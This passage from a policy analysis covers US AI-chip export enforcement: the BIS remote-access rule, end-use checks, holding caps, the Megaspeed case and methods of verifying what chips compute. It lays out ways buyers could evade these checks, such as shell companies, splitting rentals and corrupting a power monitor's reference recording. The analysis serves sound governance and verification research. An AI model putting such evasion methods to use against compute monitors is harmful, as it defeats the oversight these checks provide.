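The rule also covers data centres that take on such tenants later. The owner or operator must then get a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

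Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who rents them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives certain reports.

| Part of the rule | What records can establish | What BIS has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for five more countries | Destination of the shipment, headquarters of the buyer | That the chips stay there |
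| Tenant's headquarters | Company registers and accounts | That the tenant is not renting for someone else |
| 12 million TPP threshold | The operator's contracts, bills and list of chips | That the operator shows BIS all of them |
| Linked data centres | Network plans and service contracts | That the operator describes its network accurately |
| Seller's knowledge | What the seller asked and what the customer answered | That the answers were true |
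| 90-day deadline | Whether an operator has a licence | That operators who need one come forward |
| Exemption for recommender systems | The operator's reports | That the tenant does nothing else with the chips |

The requirement for the five countries depends mostly on records that BIS or the exporter already has. For most of the other requirements, good records exist, but usually with a foreign data centre operator that earns money from the tenant. BIS can demand those records when it considers a licence application, but it may never contact an operator that doesn't apply.

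How much a seller has to find out depends on what counts as "knowledge". If only certainty counted, sellers would do best to ask no questions. US export law avoids this by also counting awareness of a high probability, and officials have lately paid more attention to that standard and to companies that ignored warning signs, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). The new rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Suppose a two-month-old cloud company with no website and funding from Shenzhen orders 5,000 chips. A seller that ships them without asking about the cloud company's own customers would have trouble claiming ignorance later.

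The standard works against careless sellers but not against buyers who lie convincingly, because a seller who asks sensible questions and gets plausible answers has not broken the rule.

Morgan Lewis describes proposed legislation in Congress that would raise the maximum civil penalty from twice to four times the value of a transaction, give officials ten years instead of five to bring a case, and reward whistleblowers. In the inequality d × a × w × L > G, higher penalties raise L and whistleblower rewards raise d. The rewards seem more useful here than the higher penalties, because the staff of a cloud company often know who the real tenant is.

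### Splitting an order between data centres

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips between two neighbouring data centres.

But a tenant could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would provide about 11 million TPP, just under the threshold, while the tenant would have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the threshold. No operator would know the total. The tenant would have trouble training one large model this way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. It could easily run finished models on them, or train ten smaller ones.

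BIS could find the pattern only by comparing the customer lists of all ten operators, and operators below the threshold have no reason to apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might add those sites together, and to comment before the consultation closes on 19 January 2027 on how it should do so.

The 90-day deadline may be the rule's best source of information, because an operator that applies has to tell BIS about Chinese tenants that BIS would otherwise struggle to discover. An operator that keeps quiet could lose its future supply of chips if it is caught, which is a serious risk for a growing cloud company. On 20 November President Trump also threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.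 Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Some operators may challenge the rule instead. Until November, BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not an export. Several of the rule's assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before then are "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster.

The rule also doesn't cover the rental of chips located in the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud, including chips in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that the Senate's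 version defines cloud services too narrowly and recommends widening the definition.

### Why purpose is hard to observe

An AI chip does the same arithmetic whatever the numbers represent. A hospital might train an image model on scans in which doctors have marked tumours, and an army might train a model of the same design on satellite pictures in which analysts have marked tanks. Both could use the same software, chips and number of FLOP. The pictures and labels would differ, but a cloud provider doesn't ordinarily see those, and it couldn't tell the two models apart by glancing at their weights.

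A provider could tell these two customers apart by requiring access to their training data, but the hospital would then have to share its patients' scans. The training data would also reveal little about how a general language model will be used, because its users decide that after training. For example, the same model can summarise medical notes or intercepted messages.

Promises about safety have the same weakness. A laboratory could promise never to use its chips to design dangerous viruses, but a model trained to predict how viruses evolve would help with that as well as with making vaccines. Rebuilding.tech points out that the chips have both civilian and military uses even under a complete ban on exports to some countries.

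Exporters usually check a buyer's purpose by having the buyer declare what it will do with the chips, then comparing the declaration with corporate records and other public evidence of the buyer's business. IAPS recommends this method for verifying end use in the near term, and suggested that cloud providers could do the same if export rules came to cover them, as the rules now partly do.

Such a comparison catches implausible lies. A phone-case wholesaler that orders 2,000 chips for "drug discovery" should fail it, but a real drug company that also works for the army should pass, because everything it has declared is true. CSET found that most repeat winners of Chinese military AI contracts were civilian companies with no reported state ownership, which suggests that customers like the drug company are common. The exporter is again checking the customer, so it learns whether the declared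 use is plausible for such a company, but nothing about what the chips are computing.

A barred use can come to light through army tenders, engineers' papers or employees who talk to journalists. But a supplier can't count on such disclosures, and they may come years after delivery. Inspections agreed between governments might not solve the problem either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, predicts technical and political barriers to verifying some AI activities, and identifies the detailed regulation of AI-enabled devices in weapons as politically very difficult.

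Regulators have mostly responded by making rules about who uses the technology instead of what they use it for. In July 2025 the software company Cadence agreed to pay a $95 million penalty for exporting chip-design tools to Chinese organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security describes as critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. The government cared about the weapons, but the offence was selling to organisations on the Entity List, which it could prove from sales records.

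The remote-access rule does the same thing on a larger scale. BIS says it wants to stop American chips from training models that support espionage, cyberattacks and weapons development, but the rule depends on where a tenant is headquartered and how many chips it rents. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital chain, but not to a British company designing something dangerous. The rule is much easier to enforce than a ban on military use would be, but it often restricts harmless uses and allows dangerous ones.

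BIS made one exception based on purpose. The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for viewers, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. Operators have to meet reporting and due-diligence conditions to use the exemption. It is still difficult to enforce, because a customer can switch chips to another purpose without changing its bill from the operator. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops advanced language models. It could rent 5,000 chips to recommend videos and give some of them to its language-model team at night.

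### What the inspectors can cover

BIS also visits customers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how these end-use checks work after a shipment:

1. A specialist in the United States goes through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments or customers.
2. An export control officer, usually based at an embassy or consulate, visits the customer to see whether the goods are there and in proper use.
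3. The specialist recommends a rating: favourable, unfavourable, or unverified if the officer could not complete the check.
4. After a bad rating, the specialist puts the customer on a watch list or refers the case to investigators.

A visit can confirm that a buyer exists and has the goods, but it is much less useful for checking what AI chips are used for. An officer inspecting a machine tool can look at the parts it is making, whereas a rack of servers looks the same whether it is processing medical scans or satellite images. The officer can still ask questions, look at the customer's records and see which organization is named at the entrance.

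BIS also cannot make many visits. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its annual report. These covered all kinds of controlled goods, and only 54 took place before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in the 2025 calendar year, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 applications. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of all the checks. BIS had 11 such officers in 2025, according to a House bill on congress.wiki, which would mean nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week.

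China gets only a small share of the visits. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected for a check 174 of the almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. That figure exaggerates the problem, because most exports are harmless and BIS chooses the riskiest. But even if a shipment of AI chips were a hundred times as likely as the average export to be visited, its chance would be only about 1%. A buyer that received 20 such shipments would have about an 18% chance of at least one visit. Large buyers are therefore easier to catch, and a smuggler has good reason to use a new company for each order.

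The audit found more serious problems after BIS had chosen a shipment to check. Of the 642 checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. BIS had never carried out 23 of them. Specialists had failed to process the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, nobody had put the Chinese company on the watch list. BIS management learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because its computer system can't send reminders about overdue checks.

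The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth a total of $1.75 million, about the price of seven H200 servers, so BIS probably didn't overlook a large shipment of AI chips this way. The 13 companies left off the watch list are more worrying, because they had failed a check or an officer had been unable to finish it, and they could still have bought more American goods without extra scrutiny. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations and has since added the companies to the list, opened investigative leads, or both.

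Money is part of the explanation. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs found that BIS's budget limited how many checks it could make abroad. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress. Much of the recent growth went to the controls on Russia and to a new office for technology supply chains. *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that BIS asked for $239 million for its defence-related work alone in 2026, about twice what it received for that work in 2024. For 2027, the request for the whole agency was $450 million. More money would pay for more officers, but GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

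IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that private auditors do much of the checking. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those that didn't follow them. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. The auditors would compete for business, and an exporter might well prefer one that finds little. As long as BIS sometimes repeats an audit itself, its power to remove accreditation should discourage lax auditing, as its power to disqualify testing laboratories does under the H200 rule.

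BIS does punish companies within its reach. It imposed $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, against $10 million the year before, and in February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum, on the toolmaker Applied Materials for sales to a company on the Entity List. But a foreign tenant that lies about its purpose has much less to fear than American sellers like Cadence and Applied Materials, which have a lot to lose.

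### What the Megaspeed investigation has established

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company on Nvidia's "no sell" list, involves all three promises. Officials have confirmed that they suspected chip diversion and that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection in Singapore.

Much of the rest is allegation. According to press reports that Johnson cites, Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion of deals for AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) reports that barred chips reached a Chinese data centre linked to Megaspeed through a cloud partner. House Democrats have asked Commerce to answer by 1 December 2026 whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's statement did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce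 official of wrongdoing.

The confirmed facts show that Commerce opened the case in 2024 but didn't ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, and that Megaspeed could keep buying from Nvidia in the meantime. If the reported $12 billion is right, Megaspeed's orders were worth more than 25 times the budget that BIS has requested for 2027.

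## Caps on how much computing power a buyer may hold

A holding cap limits how much computing power a buyer or country may possess or rent. A supplier can limit how many chips a buyer gets even if it can't see what the buyer does with them. Caps matter for safety because the amount of computation that goes into a model roughly indicates how capable it will be.

The computing power a buyer holds is the safety-relevant quantity that a supplier can count best, because the supplier only has to add up its own shipments. It can see before delivery that an order would take the buyer over the cap, and enforce the cap by refusing the order. The volume ratio for H200 sales to China, which works in much the same way, was one of the few H200 terms that BIS could enforce if it wanted to.

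### What a supplier's total leaves out

Suppose a supplier caps a buyer at 10,000 H100s and has sold it 8,000. The buyer could still have more than 10,000 in any of these ways:

- It bought chips from another company. Nvidia doesn't know what AMD has sold.
- It bought chips second-hand, or through a subsidiary that the supplier took for a separate customer.
- It rents chips from a cloud provider.
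- It bought chips before the supplier started counting.
- It buys chips made in its own country.

The total can also be too high, because chips break and owners sell them.

A government that licenses every seller can deal with the first problem by adding up all the licences, and with some of the others if it also demands ownership records and controls rentals. But it can't count chips made outside its jurisdiction. That matters a lot for a cap on China, because American licences don't cover the chips that Huawei makes, but hardly at all for a cap on Brazil, which makes no advanced AI chips.

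### The AI Diffusion Rule's allocations

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, is the fullest scheme of holding caps so far. Companies from the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy AI chips for use in those places without a licence. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS continued to presume that it would deny licences. It set caps for all other countries, including Poland and India.

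The default cap was 790 million TPP per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, or 50,000 H100s. BIS could double it for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The count was to work as follows:

1. An exporter applies for a licence, states the total TPP and attaches a purchase order, so that nobody can reserve part of the allocation without a real sale.
2. BIS presumes that it will approve the application as long as the country is below its allocation.
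3. BIS adds the licensed TPP to the country's total and publishes the totals.
4. Once the country has used up its allocation, BIS refuses further applications.

This cap is about as enforceable as a supply condition can be, because BIS receives the evidence with the application and can still withhold the chips when it decides.

But data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end users" with their own allowances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these operators' chips would not count towards the country's allocation. An approved national operator could hold up to 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025 (40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (320,000 H100s). The bureau chose these figures to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced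 models to need. A country with three such operators could have held about a million H100s by 2027, or about 20 times its allocation.

American and allied companies could get a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. They could place no more than 25% of their total computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and more as it grew.

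The weakest part was an exception for small orders. Any company outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up its country's allocation. The limit applied to the buyer's combined purchases from all sellers, so each seller had to rely on the buyer to certify its total. According to rebuilding.tech, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars. Twenty shell companies could have collected 34,000 H100s in a year, and each could have truthfully certified its own purchases.

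BIS would have received the certificates, so it might have noticed twenty new companies at the same address, but it would have had much more trouble spotting twenty with no visible connection. Rebuilding.tech proposed cutting the limit to 200 H100s in countries with a high risk of smuggling, unless the chips had approved security features. Collecting 34,000 H100s would then take 170 shell companies, which is much harder to hide.

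BIS counted exports only from January 2025, so chips a country had bought earlier did not count toward the cap. It also stopped counting chips once their owner lost, broke, moved or resold them. That is reasonable for a cap on what a buyer actually holds, but BIS would often have had to rely on the owner's report. An operator that reported 5,000 working H100s as scrap could have ordered 5,000 more.

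### Security terms for approved operators

In return for larger allowances, approved operators had to accept many security conditions. They had to give BIS an inventory of the chips in each building every six months, and let it inspect their records and sites. National operators also had to list their customers and show they could verify that chips had stayed in the country.

An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that an operator met the US government's strictest cloud-security standard for unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted and report stolen chips within 30 days.

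An inspector could check most of these conditions by visiting the site or reading documents. The inventory is especially useful because BIS could compare it with the sellers' records. If Nvidia had delivered 60,000 chips and the operator listed 52,000, someone would have to account for the other 8,000. The same list of conditions also made operators responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for unlawful surveillance or censorship, which is as hard to enforce as any other promise about purpose.

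The penalty was well designed because a growing operator always had something to lose. BIS could revoke an operator's approval in one country or worldwide, and the allowances rose on a fixed schedule. An operator that had filled its allowance in early 2026 would have held about 120,000 H100s and could have added another 150,000 by the end of the year. If caught breaking the conditions, it would have kept the first 120,000 but lost access to the rest. The schedule kept L high for three years in the inequality d × a × w × L > G.

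### From published caps to private approvals

Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule remained legally in place, and companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

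BIS had promised a simpler replacement. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule then formally removed most of the old one. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips. A future administration that wanted to bring back caps would therefore already have part of the legal authority it needed.

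In the meantime, the government negotiated with large buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the limit as one on computing power, so neither company could get around it by choosing faster chips.

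A GB300 processor does about two and a half times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, so each company's limit was close to 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is slightly less than the 100,000 the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator at the time.

The security terms are harder to compare because the government didn't publish them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Publication would also help with enforcement, since an engineer at G42 could hardly report a violation without knowing the terms, and it would show other buyers what standard they would have to meet.

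The quantity limit on G42 lasted less than eight months. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The exemption also covered American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI.

| Arrangement | Limit in H100-equivalents | Security terms |
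|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation | 50,000 for 2025–2027, or 100,000 with government assurances | Those in each licence |
| Diffusion Rule, approved national operator | 100,000 at the end of 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | Detailed and public |
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Nearly 90,000 each | "Rigorous" but unpublished |
| Approved companies in the UAE, July 2026 | No licence needed, so no limit through licensing | Depend on the company's approval |

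The official reasons that Freifeld reports were the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. None concerned how well G42 had looked after its chips. A government that will lift a cap for diplomatic reasons may also overlook a breach for similar reasons, which is a problem for the fourth test. Dropping the licences also makes chips harder to count, because BIS used to learn the quantity from each application and now has to rely on whatever reports sellers and buyers send it.

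### What a cap means for a training run

A cap limits how fast a buyer can compute. How much computation the buyer can put into one model also depends on how long it is willing to wait:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, again taken as 40%. The remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Each performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, so in 90 days they would perform

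760 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The same chips would take roughly 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a buyer would need about 32,500 H100s, or about 514 million TPP.

| Cap | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (remote-access threshold) | 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.5 years |
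| 26.9 million TPP (one year of small orders) | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 years |
| 790 million TPP (country allocation) | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 58 days |
| 5,064 million TPP (approved operator, 2027) | 320,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 days |

A holding cap therefore slows a large training run without forbidding it. The two small caps slow it so much that hardly anyone would try. A ten-year run would be pointless, because the chips would wear out and much better models would appear long before it finished.

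The larger caps would have allowed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. A country that put its whole allocation in one data centre could have finished such a run in two months. The caps suited BIS's aim of keeping other countries behind while letting them develop models "short of the frontier", which it expected to be well past 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. The caps would be far too loose for a supplier that considered 10²⁶ FLOP dangerous in itself. That supplier would have to limit the run directly, and it couldn't tell from delivery records how long a buyer's chips had worked on one model.

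One advantage of a cap over a limit on training runs is that it also restricts what a buyer can do with a finished model. A company with 760 H100s can run only a limited number of copies at once, even if someone else trained the model or the company stole it.

### Chips that nobody has counted

A buyer can also exceed a cap by keeping chips where the supplier won't find them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who published their survey in July 2026, divide the enforcement of an agreement on AI hardware into three problems:

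- keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the control system
- finding existing chips that are already outside it
- preventing chips inside it from being put to forbidden uses

A holding cap depends on solving the first two problems. The paper considers the first solvable because so few companies can make the chips and their parts. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If suppliers tracked every new chip, the second problem would concern only chips sold before the tracking began.

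Koopmanschap and Barten expect the second problem to become unmanageable first. They think further research could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI left untraced, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Any real one would probably be far smaller, since reaching the limit would require one owner to gather all the missing chips in one place.

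A supplier could look for hidden clusters in satellite images, which don't require the other country's permission. Cooling equipment is the best clue. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and can fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers and often cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual.

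The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. The four it missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity records have a similar limit. According to an estimate in the survey, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. An investigator could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but there are too many above 0.1 megawatts to visit them all. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. The supplier would also need the local electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre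 would not allow.

Detection gets much harder below roughly 10,000 H100s, at least if nobody is trying to hide the site. If the operator is deliberately concealing it, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. A supplier could be fairly confident of finding a buyer that secretly held ten times as many chips in an ordinary data centre, but much less confident of finding one that exceeded a cap of 760 by 5,000. One proposed international agreement in the survey, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Satellites could not find clusters anywhere near that small, so the agreement would depend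 on tracking chips from the factory, on informants and on owners' honesty.

### Why a fixed cap gets looser

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of AI research, so the pace may now be faster.

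If the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance still halves every eight months, the same chips become about 2.8 times as useful for training each year, and eight times as useful in two years. By late 2028, the 760 H100s that the remote-access rule allows could do as much as about 6,000 can today. In under two months, they could train a model that would take them 13 months now. If the halving time is 14 months, the chips would be about three times as useful after two years, and if it is 5 months, nearly 30 times.

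To offset this at the eight-month rate, BIS would have to cut the threshold from 12 million TPP to 1.5 million over those two years. The lower threshold equals about 95 H100s, which would fit in the shipping container.

The Diffusion Rule's cap for an approved operator rose eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027. If training methods also became eight times as efficient, the operator could do the equivalent of 64 times as much training. The rising cap made sense because BIS wanted to keep these operators a year behind an advancing frontier. A supplier that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach needs a cap that falls as training becomes more efficient.

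A falling cap is much harder to enforce. A supplier can keep a buyer under a constant or rising cap by refusing orders, but a buyer that already holds the maximum would have to switch off or give up working chips each time the cap fell. The supplier would have to check that the buyer had done so, and could punish a refusal only by withholding chips that the buyer was no longer supposed to receive. Petrie's expiring licences would solve this, because the supplier could renew fewer of them each year, but no AI chip on sale has them.

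## Conditions on what the chips compute

Since a holding cap only slows a large training run, a supplier that wants to rule one out has to make the buyer promise not to attempt it. It could ask for any of these commitments:

- **Training-run limit:** the buyer puts no more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, into any one model.
- **Inference only:** the buyer uses the chips to run finished models, which is called inference, and never to train new ones.
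- **Declared work only:** the buyer reports every job and runs nothing else.

The last of these doesn't say which jobs are acceptable, but a supplier that knew every job could check many other rules.

Delivery records can't show whether a buyer has kept any of these promises, because the seller's invoices are the same whatever the chips compute. Compliance with laws based on the size of a training run is also hard to check. The European Union puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and from October 2023 to January 2025 the United States required reports of runs above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that American, European and British regulators had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them.

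The supplier would therefore have to make workload verification a condition of sale, requiring the buyer to accept some method of confirming what the chips compute.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Most designs for workload verification build on a proposal by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It works roughly like this:

1. Each chip occasionally computes a hash of the model weights in its memory, and signs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
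2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the code, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners and ask the developer which declared run produced the hashes on them.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of that run on computers that both sides trust, and compare the resulting weights with the saved copies.

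The saved copies have to form an unbroken chain from the random numbers that training starts with to the finished model. Otherwise, a developer could split one forbidden run into two permitted ones and present them as separate models.

Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the computation to detect a forbidden run. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s. The owner of 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so a forbidden run of that size would use 8% of them. If the owner hid the run behind false records, inspectors who checked 36 randomly chosen chip-hours would have a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. For an owner with a million H100s, the run would use 0.8% of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors would need about 370 checks for the same chance of detection.

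The owner could also leave the run out of its records. To prevent this, inspectors can use "compute accounting" (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*), which requires the data centre to account for so many of its chip-hours that too few are left for a violation. The owner of 100,000 H100s would have to account for more than 92% of the year's chip-hours. Inspectors would also need to know how fast each job could have run, because the owner could report ten hours for a job that took six and use the other four for something else.

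*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system that does much of the record-keeping and re-running. Liu and Sharma built it to make machine-learning research easier to reproduce. At every training step, the system adds fingerprints of the model's parameters, the data and the state of the training algorithm to a signed chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory at the largest size. Mathematical proofs of correct training would make repeating steps unnecessary, but they are usually too slow to be practical.

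The system would need changes before a chip supplier could rely on it. A small program on the trainer's own machine signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter it. That assumption may be fair for a university laboratory, but not for a state that wants to hide a weapons project. The records also cover only the declared model, so a supplier couldn't use them to detect another model that the same developer trained and didn't declare.

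### Watching from outside the chip

In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested whether a monitor could recognise training when the operator was trying to disguise it. At least three research projects have since done so.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) taught a program to recognise training from readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These readings reveal nothing directly about the code or data. The researchers then spent five rounds devising ways to hide training from the program and improving the program in response.

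Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of an H200. In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works out how every weight should change, and updates the weights. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks this drop. They tried four ways of hiding the drop, which slowed training by 28% to 69%.

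The third project tested for undeclared work on a chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's electrical current during its declared activities, which were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor then flagged any current that looked different, without having been given any examples of model training.

| Test | Hardware and models | Main result | Weakest result |
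|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of Nvidia chip, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training, with 3.06% of other runs wrongly flagged | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 models with 4–21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work; at least 99% detection for three disguises | 48–88% detection when small updates were mixed into inference, or at least 98% with an added rule |
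| Kimpson | One H200, one model with 168 million parameters | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of disguised training flagged; all 188 hidden episodes caught; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | Hidden training missed, with no warning, if the operator had corrupted the reference recording |

The first two methods suit an inference-only condition because they look for training. Kimpson's method suits a declared-work condition. Its alarm means only that the chip did something not previously recorded. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. None of the three methods can check a training-run limit on its own, because the sensors don't show which model the chip is training.

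Rahman and Tajdari's method could be useful first in the cloud, where tenants can't alter the readings that the provider collects. A chip's owner, by contrast, can falsify its readings unless the hardware prevents it. A cloud provider could make inference-only use a term of the rental, check for training with almost no overhead, and close the account of a tenant who breaks the rule. The provider would still have to investigate before acting, since the method wrongly flagged about one in 33 runs that involved no training.

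False alarms would be a bigger problem in a large data centre. If every chip produced one in 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate rests on a single alarm from an idle chip, so the true figure could be very different. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as would happen during a large training run.

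The reference recording is a more serious weakness, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run. The monitor still raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working normally. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and occasionally run disguised training themselves to check whether the monitor detected it.

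Power use can also set an upper limit on how much a chip has computed, since every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how tight that limit is for Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. An operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. Even within one format, the energy varied about twofold, mostly because of the numbers being multiplied. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy than inspectors have to allow for and use the difference for hidden work.

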